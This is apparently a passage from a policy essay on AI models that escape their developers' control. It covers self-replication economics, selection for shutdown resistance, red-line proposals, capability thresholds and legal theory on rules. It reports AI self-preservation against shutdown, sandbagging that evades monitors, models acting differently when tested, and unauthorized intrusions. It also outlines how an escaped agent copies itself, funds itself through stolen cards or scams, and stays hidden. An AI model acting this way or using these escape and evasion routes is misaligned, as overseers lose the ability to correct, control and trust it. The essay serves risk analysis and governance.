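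To copy itself, the agent gets access to a server, installs OpenClaw, copies the text files across and starts the new agent. According to the essay, these steps are all well within the abilities of current models. Money is a bigger obstacle, although some hosting companies offer free accounts, and an agent might find an owner's saved credit card or earn something from odd jobs or scams. Starting a copy could cost far less than the $50 assumed in the growth calculation. At $10, with the same earnings and running costs, the population would grow by 48% a day before subtracting removals.

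Such an agent would depend on other companies' services. Hosting companies could shut down its servers, payment firms could freeze its funds, and security researchers could exploit flaws in the software that runs it. The company that supplies the model could also refuse its requests, which would stop every copy using that model at once. Refusing requests was a powerful way to intervene when the essay appeared, because only the most advanced models could work as long-running agents.

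The model may even refuse without the company stepping in. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread from agent to agent, describes an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 whose personality file told it to pressure other agents into rewriting their own files. The agent refused and described the scheme as a worm. An agent running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro received a similar message and refused to copy it into its own file. These two examples don't show how often models refuse, and both schemes were fairly blatant. An agent that split its plan into innocent-looking requests might meet less resistance.

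Renting also lets an escaped agent improve with almost no effort. It can switch to a better model when one is released, or the company may upgrade the model it already uses. An agent that was too unreliable to run a scam in March might manage one in September with the same 50 kilobytes of text. A capability test at the time of the escape would not have measured this, because the better model did not yet exist. But the agent can rent only what the company sells to everyone else. Defenders can use the same model, usually with more money to spend on it, and the company can add safeguards before releasing it.

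If a company cuts the agent off, the agent can try another supplier or an open-weight model. The best open models were only months behind the best closed ones in late 2025, so the agent might not lose much ability. *Persona self replication experiment*, published in April 2026, tested whether a persona, a character that a model adopts, could survive such a move. The persona directed changes to the weights of other models, including Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and had difficulty telling the resulting copy from itself. This is some evidence that an agent could keep its character and aims when it changes models, but not that it would become more capable. An agent that moved to an open model would also no longer benefit from the company's upgrades.

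*Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that these agents will do roughly the kind of harm that computer viruses do, through scams, spam and wasted computing power. It does not present them as a likely threat to civilisation, but they could be a lasting nuisance. In 2021, law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop a malicious program called Emotet, but it was spreading again within a year.

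### Selection for resistance to shutdown

Evolution by natural selection requires a population whose members differ, pass on their differences, and reproduce at different rates because of them. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI agents could meet all these conditions, and that self-preserving agents would be among those more likely to replace humans and other AIs. In April 2026, a team that included researchers from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution might soon emerge. They compared trying to contain such systems to treating an infection with antibiotics, which leaves the most resistant bacteria alive unless the treatment works completely.

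The growth calculation shows how this might happen. Suppose there are 1,000 escaped copies, with the same earnings and costs as before, and ten of them are better hidden than the rest. Defenders remove 5% of the well-hidden copies each day and 12% of the others, and each new copy is as well hidden as the one it was copied from. The total falls for about eight weeks, to roughly 380, so the defenders appear to be winning even though the well-hidden copies are multiplying throughout. After 120 days there are about 2,260 copies, and 98% of them are well hidden.

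Much depends on whether new copies inherit the difference that helped an earlier copy survive. A copy that survives only because it is on a forgotten server cannot pass that advantage on. Unless something retrains them, exact copies of a model's weights can differ only in their instructions, memory and surroundings. Agents that spread as text can vary more easily, because each can add to its own files and pass the additions on.

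Agents already vary in how they respond to being shut down. *SurvAIval* (2026) found that a coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory showed self-preservation in 10% of trials, rising to 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Across all the trials with self-preservation, agents cited their own fate in 37%, their task in 30% and other people in 19%. The researchers could not establish the agents' real motives, but selection would not depend on them, because a copy that stays running to protect a clinic's notes survives just as well as one that wants to exist. The researchers did not test whether agents would pass these tendencies on to copies.

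Selection could also make a population harder to remove without making it any more dangerous. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that the underlying model's abilities limit how far its agents can evolve. Better instructions might help a weak model hide, and perhaps help it use the skills it has, but they cannot turn it into a much stronger model. Selection would therefore support the argument's first premise, that nobody can remove the system, more than the claim that the system will eventually cause a disaster.

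In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that AI has so far evolved more like farm animals than wild ones, because people choose which systems to copy and generally prefer obedient and helpful ones. The Hungarian team and its colleagues had argued that domestication is a poor comparison because people breed AI for intelligence, which might make it harder to control. Boudry answers that chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

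This disagreement matters less once an AI has escaped. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will decide, at least initially, which systems receive computing power and so get to multiply, but they would not control an escaped population that funds itself. Boudry accepts this, and thinks it plausible that some AIs will eventually "go feral" and that they would be very hard to eradicate. One reader of Boudry's essay added that an escaped AI would start with the traits its developers had given it, just as feral dogs still wag their tails.

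Boudry expects an arms race with escaped AIs that neither side wins permanently, rather than the end of the world. Computer viruses have competed with antivirus software for decades without causing a catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The record of computer viruses is reassuring about weak models, but less so about models that can plan and adapt, because no virus has had those abilities.

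Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that society should not wait for proof. They point to the experiments in which AI systems copied themselves and broke into other machines. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but think the abilities could let uncontrolled evolution begin. They also cite the precautionary principle to argue that people should prepare for the worst possible outcome when the possibilities include the collapse of society.

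They quote the 1992 Rio Declaration's version of the principle, which calls for "cost-effective measures". For a weak escape, these might include recording it, finding out how it happened and removing the copies while there are still few of them. The growth calculation supports acting early, since ten copies are much easier to remove than thousands. But these measures are worthwhile even if the chance of a later disaster is very small, so they can be justified without calling the escape a catastrophe.

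### Early escapes and later ones

A weak escape could also be followed by a disaster it didn't cause. *What if Agent 4 breaks out* compares several fictional scenarios about AIs that replicate freely. In the timeline its author was planning, uncontrolled replication begins in mid-2026, with AIs too dumb to matter much. A far more powerful system, Agent-4, escapes from a leading AI company in October 2027, so the story could end badly even if the early AIs never became dangerous themselves.

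Ngo made a similar point with an analogy. If the United States and China were racing to invent a weapon far more destructive than nuclear bombs, North Korea's weapons programme would still be a problem, but a much smaller one, and the programme would fall further behind as the race went on. The analogy fits an escaped model that has to rely on its own resources better than one that can rent or steal what the leaders build. One participant in the exchange suggested that escaped AIs with good hacking skills might steal the laboratories' progress. A weak model would have trouble doing so, however, because those laboratories are among the harder targets.

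Whether an escaped model could become dangerous later should therefore be assessed separately from what it can do now. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing the "evolvability" of the whole system around a model, not only the model. For an escaped agent, it would make sense to ask whether it can pay for copies of itself, whether those copies inherit changes, and whether it can move to a better model.

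The student's news summariser would score close to zero on all of these. It earns nothing, makes no copies and runs the same small model from its own disk. If the student had connected it to a hosted model, its abilities might have improved with every upgrade. But it would still have been collecting headlines, and it would have stopped when the bank card expired and payments to the model's provider ended.

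## Counting every escape as catastrophic

The student's news summariser is harmless and would probably stay harmless, but it counts as a catastrophe under the every-escape rule. Few people would defend that result on its own. The case for the rule is that attempts to exclude harmless escapes would go wrong too often, and that some absurd results are worth accepting to avoid missing a dangerous escape.

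### The case for a line without exceptions

If every escape counts as a catastrophe, someone who discovers one can often classify it the same day. Suppose a hosting company finds an unfamiliar agent on one of its servers. Its staff can check who is paying for the server, ask that customer about the agent, and see whether the agent stays off after they shut it down. Finding out what the agent can do takes much longer, and the company may not know which model it has found.

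The rule also gives a developer less room to dispute whether an escape was a catastrophe. After an escape, the developer usually knows more about the model than anyone else and has a strong incentive to conclude that it was harmless. A regulator who had to prove otherwise would need tests that the developer is best placed to run. Under the every-escape rule, the results of those tests don't affect the classification.

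Governments might also find it easier to agree on a ban on escapes that covers every model than on one with a capability threshold. Countries with different models and testing methods would want the threshold in different places, and they might have to reveal something about their best models to show which side of it those models were on.

Finally, the rule forbids the step that makes later harm hard to stop. Nobody can count on recalling every copy of an escaped model, and even a weak one might become dangerous later, so punishing an escape afterwards is a poor substitute for preventing it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), a post on the OECD's AI policy site, accepts that fines and criminal penalties can address some harms but argues that they cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control.

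This argument is least convincing for weak models, because their escape usually makes little later harm possible. But the speed of the rule, the developer's self-interest and the difficulty of agreeing on a threshold matter however weak the model is.

### Red lines against self-copying

Several groups have proposed international bans close to this rule, usually as part of a list of "red lines" that no AI system may cross. One such list came out of a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). A project of the research organisation FAR.AI hosted the meeting, and FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) lists the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among those present. The participants presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials during the meeting.

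IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a ban on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, and it sets no capability threshold. Some of the statement's other red lines do have thresholds. The one on cyberattacks, for example, covers only those that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The statement also calls for thresholds of computing power or capability to decide which models developers must register.

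The Beijing line doesn't quite match the every-escape rule. It concerns what a system is *able* to do, so a model can cross it without leaving its developer's computers. Read literally, the line may already cover some of the fairly small models that copied themselves in Pan and colleagues' tests. The researchers had approved the copying, but the Beijing wording also requires human assistance, and it is debatable whether the login details and ready-made scripts counted as assistance. The line also doesn't cover the student's news summariser, which has kept running after its permission ended but hasn't copied itself.

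The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by CeSIA and The Future Society, asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie is a lead organiser, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it. One example it gives is a ban on developing or deploying systems that can replicate themselves without explicit human authorisation. This version doesn't specify a level of capability either, but it omits the requirement for assistance. The organisers do not endorse any particular line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. They argue that red lines are feasible because they are "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree".

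Some evidence supports this. Workshops in five countries independently arrived at the same six kinds of unacceptable risk, including loss of control, according to their organisers. But agreeing that loss of control is unacceptable is much easier than agreeing on a rule against it. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes a meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries in London in December 2025. The participants thought governments were likely to avoid binding international limits for the time being. They mentioned attempts at self-replication among the unacceptable risks, but the limits they discussed covered other matters, such as whether advanced models should have access to large financial and cloud computing services.

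Many participants also worried that red lines would be purely symbolic without technical means of verification. A ban that includes weak models would be especially hard to verify. Inspectors could plausibly track the large data centres that run the most capable models, but they could not check every laptop on which a small model might be copying itself.

### When crossing a line is not a catastrophe

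The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article that Stuart Russell and other members of one of its expert councils wrote in March 2025, lists three properties that a red line should ideally have:

- Clarity: the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable.
- Obvious unacceptability: violations are severe harms and clearly outside what society accepts.
- Universality: the line applies consistently across contexts, places and times.

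A ban on unapproved self-copying is fairly clear because copying involves identifiable actions and outcomes. *AI governance through global red lines* contrasts it with a ban on "power-seeking", which is hard to define because a system might gather resources for a harmless purpose that its user chose. The post recommends setting out what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. For escapes, a model that spreads through hijacked machines is clearly unacceptable. The forgotten news summariser and an agent that keeps calling a hosted model with stolen credentials are both in the grey area. Regulators would need to settle cases like these in advance.

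The ban also does well on universality, because nobody has to move a threshold as models and defences improve. But an escape by a weak model, which is the case in dispute, is not a severe harm, so it is not obviously unacceptable. The World Economic Forum article includes self-replication among its possible red lines. It also acknowledges that some of these red lines lack one or more of the three properties, and gives advice on weapons of mass destruction, defamation and discrimination as examples.

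Enforcing a rule every time can still make sense even if most violations do no harm. Railways forbid drivers to pass a red signal and investigate when one does, but they don't call each case a crash, since most of these trains stop safely. The Forum's list includes bans on AI systems that pretend to be human and on false statements that damage someone's reputation. Both behaviors may deserve a strict ban, but a single violation isn't a catastrophe.

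So someone can support a red line against self-copying but reject the every-escape rule, under which every crossing also counts as a catastrophe. A supporter of the rule needs a reason to count even harmless crossings as catastrophes.

### Why rules cover harmless cases

Legal theorists have studied this problem with more ordinary rules. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalisation that people follow even where it serves its purpose badly. A minimum driving age of 16, for example, is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. The rule is over-inclusive because it also bars responsible 15-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it lets reckless 40-year-olds drive.

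The every-escape rule is meant to prevent large-scale harm by AI systems that nobody can stop. It is too broad for that purpose because it covers the news summariser, and it also misses an agent that brings down a power grid in an afternoon and then stops.

When a rule doesn't serve its purpose in a particular case, officials can treat it as a rule of thumb and set it aside. A restaurant that bans dogs would then admit a well-behaved guide dog. Or officials can follow the rule simply because it is the rule. In Schauer's account, a rule constrains only the officials who follow it for that reason.

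Making the obvious exception for the news summariser would replace the every-escape rule with a different one. If officials can excuse any escape that turns out to be harmless, they are applying the damage rule, and if they can excuse any escape by a weak model, they are applying the capability rule. The every-escape rule makes a difference only in cases where calling the escape a catastrophe looks wrong.

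Schauer sometimes wants such a rule because officials make mistakes when they are free to depart from it. A police officer who wants to listen in on a suspect without a court order may sincerely believe, perhaps correctly, that this would prevent serious crimes and do no harm. Many people, including Schauer, would still be reluctant to let police officers decide this for themselves. The summary of Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules* (1991) describes rules more generally as ways to divide power among decision-makers.

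A developer who thinks its escaped model was harmless is in a similar position to the police officer, and also has a financial interest in the answer. Schauer adds that people tend to overestimate their own judgment, so even an honest developer might sensibly give up the right to decide. This is a strong argument for taking the decision away from developers, but it doesn't show that nobody should make it. An independent body with access to the model could judge its capability without the same conflict of interest, though it would make some mistakes too.

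### Weighing the mistakes

Schauer argues that it is reasonable to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand decisions to one that makes ten, even if officials could have spotted some of the six at the time. But how much harm each mistake does also matters. Suppose 1,000 models escape and 10 of them are dangerous. Under the every-escape rule, officials treat all 1,000 as catastrophes, so they raise 990 false alarms but miss no dangerous escapes. Under the capability rule, assessors might judge one of the dangerous models to be weak and 5% of the weak ones to be dangerous. They would then raise about 50 false alarms and miss one dangerous escape.

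The every-escape rule makes far more mistakes in this example, but it is still the better rule if one missed dangerous escape costs more than the 940 or so extra false alarms. If each false alarm leads to a report that takes $5,000 of staff time, the extra alarms cost $4.7 million in total, which seems reasonable. If each one leads to a data centre being taken offline at a cost of $10 million, they cost $9.4 billion, almost as much as the damage from NotPetya.

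Reaching a decision also takes work. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, whose content a court or official works out afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving "too fast" is a standard. A rule takes more work to write, because lawmakers have to decide the answer in advance, but less work to apply and follow. The extra work at the start is worthwhile if similar situations come up often. If they are rare and differ a lot, it may take less work to wait and judge each one.

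Suppose a rule about escapes would cost $2 million to draw up and $1,000 to apply to each case. A standard such as "report serious escapes" might cost $200,000 to draw up but $50,000 to apply to each case, because experts would have to decide what was serious. The rule costs $1.8 million more at the start but saves $49,000 per case, so it is cheaper overall from the 37th case onwards.

Minor escapes could easily be that frequent. Forgotten servers and badly configured sandboxes are likely to produce many similar events, which suits a fixed rule. Escapes by highly capable models will probably be rarer and more varied, and the stakes would be high enough to justify judging each one carefully. This is awkward for the every-escape rule, because the cases a fixed rule handles most efficiently are the ones that least deserve to count as catastrophes.

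Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from how simple a law should be. A rule can have exceptions as long as lawmakers write them down beforehand, as in "no dogs except guide dogs". The capability rule and the damage rule therefore count as rules if lawmakers define their thresholds in advance. Kaplow's argument is against leaving officials to decide what is serious. It supports the every-escape rule over the other two only because that rule avoids the expense of measuring capability or damage.

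### Dangerous until shown otherwise

A milder version of the rule would treat every escape as catastrophic only until someone showed that it wasn't. Schauer describes such presumptions, in which officials assume that something is true until they have enough evidence against it. Here, officials would assume that the escaped model was dangerous, so they could act at once, and any doubt would count against the developer.

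Schauer also describes a stronger kind of presumption, in which officials know all the facts and still follow the rule unless they have a very good reason not to. They would treat the news summariser's escape as a catastrophe even though they knew it was harmless, and would make an exception only if, say, enforcing the rule meant cutting off a hospital. This would stop developers from talking officials out of applying the rule, but most of the absurd results would remain.

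The milder presumption seems better suited to escapes. It also puts the burden of proof on developers, as supporters of red lines want. IDAIS wanted developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, and its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* called for them to demonstrate this to their national authorities.

But the presumption lets developers argue again that their models were harmless. The outcome would then depend largely on how strong their evidence had to be, and capability is hard to judge. If regulators demanded something close to proof, few developers could provide it, and nearly every escape would still count as a catastrophe. *AI governance through global red lines* concludes that the developers of many current language models probably could not prove that their systems would stay within a given red line. Proving that an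 escaped model was harmless might be just as hard.

### Effort spent on harmless escapes

If every escape sets off an emergency response, most of the effort will go to harmless cases. Suppose that 200 escapes are discovered in a year, two of them dangerous, and that a response team has time to investigate 40 properly. If the team treats all escapes alike and picks at random, there is a 64% chance that it will investigate neither of the dangerous ones and a 4% chance that it will investigate both.

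A supporter of the rule can reply that the team should first sort the cases by how urgent they look. A quick check of which model escaped and what it had access to might put both dangerous cases near the top. Some of the work on harmless cases would also uncover security faults worth fixing.

This works well if the rule is only meant to ensure that every case reaches the team. But the team would sort cases by capability and possible damage, so it would not be treating every escape as a catastrophe.

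### A word that stops conveying danger

People learn what a warning means partly from what happens after it. If officials announce 50 AI catastrophes and none of them harms anyone, the public will reasonably take the next announcement less seriously. Officials would also need another word for the escapes that were disasters.

However, making light of early escapes could be just as harmful. If governments dismiss ten escapes by weak models, developers may conclude that the rule against escapes is negotiable, and the rule may be hard to restore by the time a dangerous model escapes. This is a good reason for every escape to have visible consequences, such as an investigation or a fine.

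Officials could call a weak model's escape a "breach" or a "violation", which would show that they took the red line seriously without exaggerating the harm. The Future Society proposes that governments use near misses as early warnings and as evidence that red lines are necessary. A near miss is more useful for this if officials describe it accurately, because people can then see how close it came to doing harm.

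### Redefining and concealing escapes

The every-escape rule stops developers from arguing about capability, but they can still argue about whether an escape happened. A developer sets many of the limits itself, so it can have fewer escapes by setting looser ones. For example, it could give all its agents permission to start copies of themselves wherever this seemed useful. If a copy then turned up on an unexpected server, the developer could claim to have approved it. The Beijing wording makes this harder by requiring explicit approval and assistance, but it doesn't specify how detailed the approval must be.

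Regulators could set some of the limits themselves, perhaps by requiring a named person to approve each new place where a model runs. They would then need exceptions for ordinary services that automatically start extra copies when demand is high, which would make the rule somewhat less simple.

A developer might also keep an escape secret. Suppose that admitting to one would cost a company $20 million in penalties and lost business, while hiding it would cost $100 million if the truth came out. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected cost of hiding it is only $10 million, so a company that cares only about money will hide it. Harmless escapes are especially easy to hide because they leave no victims to complain. A company could even avoid learning about them by monitoring its agents less closely.

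Governments can make discovery more likely through outside audits and legal protection for employees who speak up. In this example, the company does better by admitting the escape once the chance of discovery is above 20%. Governments can also reduce or waive penalties for companies that report escapes. In the United States, pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty, which helps the authorities learn about problems before they cause a crash. But leniency is hard to combine with the every-escape rule, because a government would have to tell the public that a catastrophe had happened while telling the company responsible that it would not be punished.

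Governments may not always want to know about an escape, either. The experts who met in London expected governments and companies to cite national security as a reason for accepting superficial human oversight.

Other rules would also tempt developers to hide things. Under the capability rule, a developer would have a reason to make its models look weaker than they are, for instance by testing them with a poor scaffold, and under the damage rule, to play down the harm. But an escape is a specific event that may leave records, so an auditor might find it easier to prove than a disputed level of capability.

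### Training models to escape only when unobserved

Heavy penalties for escapes could also affect how developers train their models. Developers can train a model to stay in its sandbox, but they can penalise only the escape attempts that their monitoring detects. A model that never tries to leave and a model that leaves only when nobody is likely to notice would do equally well in this training.

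Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts to escape in a month and the developer detects 800 of them. After training, it makes 100 attempts, mostly of a kind that the monitoring misses, and the developer detects five. The developer sees a fall of more than 99%, but undetected attempts have fallen only from 200 to 95.

Training might instead make the model generally reluctant to leave, which would be much better. But developers can't assume this has happened, since the London experts noted that some advanced models already behave differently when they detect that someone is observing them.

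The every-escape rule could make this problem worse by giving developers a strong reason to eliminate visible escapes even in weak models. Clumsy attempts by weak models are among the easiest to detect and study, and they may be the best chance to learn why models try to escape. But if training will teach some models to hide their attempts, it is better for this to happen first with weak models, which will probably hide them badly.

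Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some of their monitoring and tests out of training, so that they can check independently whether the attempts have really stopped. They can also look for the cause of each attempt before they train against it. These precautions make sense under any rule that penalises escapes, but they take time, and a company held responsible for every escape as a catastrophe will be under pressure to reduce the number of recorded attempts quickly.

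## Counting only escapes by capable models

The capability rule removes most of that pressure for weak models, because their escapes no longer count as catastrophes. The main objection is that the rule requires someone to decide which models are weak, which is often very hard.

### Why ability matters

A threat model that ends in catastrophe is supposed to track large-scale harm, which only a capable model can cause. An endpoint that ignores capability mostly tracks how well people secure their machines. Suppose one company lets a small model escape onto forgotten servers 50 times in a year, while another loses control of one copy of a model that can break into banks. Counting every escape as a catastrophe would mean 50 catastrophes for the first company and only one for the second. A government that used these counts to assign inspectors would focus on the first company, even though the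 second company's escape is more dangerous.

Barnett accepts that some autonomous models might spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm. Under Barnett's plan for restraining AI development, governments would ban training runs above a certain size but let people keep using existing models, on the grounds that these are not catastrophically dangerous. If someone created a dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even the small groups of chips that could run it, which Barnett thinks might be prohibitively difficult. Applying the same monitoring to every model would extend it to ordinary laptops.

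Ability is only part of the risk, however. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) divides the risk from a company's internal models into means, motive and opportunity, and harm requires all three. The capability rule is based only on means, so it will count some escapes by models that would never have hurt anyone, such as a highly capable version of the student's news summariser.

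This seems acceptable, because the other two factors are easier to supply after an escape. The escape provides much of the opportunity, since the developer's monitoring no longer applies. Criminals can provide the motive. Delaney and colleagues point out that people who obtain a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safety measures. It is usually much harder to give a weak model abilities it lacks.

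### Choosing the level

Regulators could set the threshold by training compute, the total calculation used to train the model. Several laws already do this. Developers know the figure without running any tests, and a model cannot lower it by performing badly. But training compute is only a rough guide to ability, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Even on the slowest estimate that Barnett cites, developers could reach the same ability two years later with a ninth of the compute, so a model as capable as one at the original threshold could fall well below it. Developers can also make some models more capable by running them for longer on each problem, which adds nothing to training compute.

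A compute threshold could therefore miss a small new model trained mainly on pathogen research and include a huge but weak one from several years ago. It is also hard to apply to an unfamiliar model, because investigators with a copy of the weights can see how large the model is but not how long its developer trained it.

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure ability more directly, for example by checking whether a model can write a working cyberattack. But Barnett warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that their results are hard to translate into a level of risk. A model might answer every exam question about viruses correctly and still be no more useful to a criminal than a textbook. Another might do badly until someone gives it a better scaffold, as Guan and colleagues did with the small model in their computer worm. If a law defines "capable" as a particular test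 score, a dangerous model will legally count as weak whenever poor testing gives it a low score. A better law would name the ability and treat the score as evidence of it.

Regulators could instead define a capable model by its ability to survive after escaping, as in the autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) threshold. This would identify models whose escape is likely to last, but it would include Barnett's examples of models that spread harmlessly and exclude a model that has expert knowledge of pathogens but can't keep a server running.

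The remaining candidate is the ability to defeat people who are trying to stop the model, which is closest to what most people mean by loss of control. Google DeepMind has used a version of this in a safety case. In *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) tested two abilities they consider necessary for scheming, which means knowingly and deceptively pursuing a goal that conflicts with the developer's. Stealth is the ability to work out how to get around oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to discover and use facts about where and how the model is running. The researchers argued that a model that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully.

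*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) gives examples of disasters that required no stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. A clumsy but fast AI agent could do similar damage, even if it would be easy to stop once people noticed it.

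Of these examples, only CrowdStrike's losses exceed the $1 billion that the external reviewers chose as their financial threshold for severe harm. Both accidents also began with trusted access, since CrowdStrike's customers had agreed to install its updates. An unauthorised agent inside a large technology company might have such access, but a copy on a rented server would first have to obtain it.

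Since each measure misses different models, regulators could count a model as capable if it exceeds any one of several levels. Suppose three measures each flag 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of weak ones. If their mistakes were unrelated, the three together would flag 97% of the dangerous models and 14% of the weak ones. The mistakes of real measures would overlap more, so regulators would gain less. Combining measures still seems sensible if missing a dangerous model is far worse than a false alarm.

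### Identifying the model

Investigators can apply these measures only if they know which model an agent runs on. If an unfamiliar agent calls a model that an AI company hosts, the company can probably identify the model from its records. If the agent has its own copy of the weights, investigators can compare the file with published ones. This will identify an exact copy of a published model, but not a retrained copy or an unpublished model.

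Even developers can be slow to find out what their models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases of its Claude models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed three cases in July 2026. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

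Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident, even though it had the records and knew which models had produced them. A hosting company dealing with somebody else's agent would have much less information. It also took time for anyone to trace the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to OpenAI's models.

Knowing which model was involved also leaves some questions open. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a UK AISI test. They could rerun the model in simulated versions of the original test and read its reasoning. The model often decided that the people were simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an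 attack would harm real people.

In this case, it was hard to understand why the model had attacked and what it would do in other circumstances. Its ability was easier to judge because the researchers could see what it managed to do. This counts in favour of the capability rule, which doesn't require investigators to establish a motive.

Investigations may become harder, though. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026), a report based partly on 25 expert interviews, examined how AI progress might affect people's ability to audit models, monitor them and investigate incidents. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

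### Scaffolds, tools and extra copies

An escaped model may also run in a very different system from the one its developer tested. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues make a similar criticism of Google DeepMind's safety case, which covered models in use inside the company. Their description of such a system has 11 components, including memory, tools, safety monitors and the people who review the work. Google DeepMind tested only one of these, the language model.

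The rest of the system can make up for abilities the model lacks. Instructions and stored memories can give the model information about its surroundings, so it needs less situational awareness. A scaffold can also break a harmful task into steps that each look harmless, so the model needs less stealth. The whole system may therefore become dangerous at a lower level of model ability than the tests were designed to detect. The external reviewers thought the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities on the tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use.

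They reached this conclusion by analysing how harm might occur, not by building such a system and measuring the effect, so they identified a gap in the safety case but not its size. An escape could leave a model more or less capable. It may have lost a good scaffold, a long memory and access to company systems, or criminals may have given it better tools. Investigators therefore need to examine its current tools and permissions as well as its old test results.

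The number of running copies also matters, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues note that the safety case did not specify it. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking into a particular network. If 1,000 copies each try once and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. The attempts probably won't be independent, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If they all lack a necessary piece of information, 1,000 attempts may be no better than one. Even so, Crawley and Tanaka's warning about tests on small groups applies to investigators who have found only one copy.

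### When models recognise tests

Earlier test results may also be misleading because the model detected it was being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses the institute's pre-release model tests. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

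A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower figure, which Anthropic obtained using tools for examining the model's internal workings. In 43% of audit transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to influence one of Mythos 5.2's choices, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not report how large the effect was or whether it made the behaviour look better or worse.

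*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment that gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, a related model, cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions opened with a sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

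XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models noticed the test. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models' awareness of tests rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

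Most of this evidence concerns how models behave, while the capability rule depends on what they can do. A model that cheats less when it expects a test hasn't hidden an ability. Deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, would be a bigger problem for the rule. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that its Astra model can sandbag when prompted and avoid detection, even by monitors designed to catch it.

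That finding shows that Astra can sandbag, but not that it does so on its own initiative. Still, a low score from a model like this is weaker evidence of low capability than the same score from a model that could not recognise a test or plan a convincing failure. Capability tests are therefore most reliable for weak models, whose escapes matter least. Testers can partly check for sandbagging by comparing the score with the model's training compute, which the model can't fake. If a model was trained with enormous compute but scores like a much smaller one, something may be wrong with the test.

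### Classifying models in advance

Supporters of the capability rule can reply that a model's capabilities should be assessed before any escape. Developers could classify each model before using it and give the result to a regulator, much as lorries that carry dangerous chemicals display hazard codes so that firefighters at a crash don't have to analyse the cargo. Developers would have time to try several scaffolds and let outsiders check the work, and no one would yet have an accident to excuse.

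Developers already do some of this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists ways this could be wrong. The models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale, and awareness of tests might be more common than it seems.

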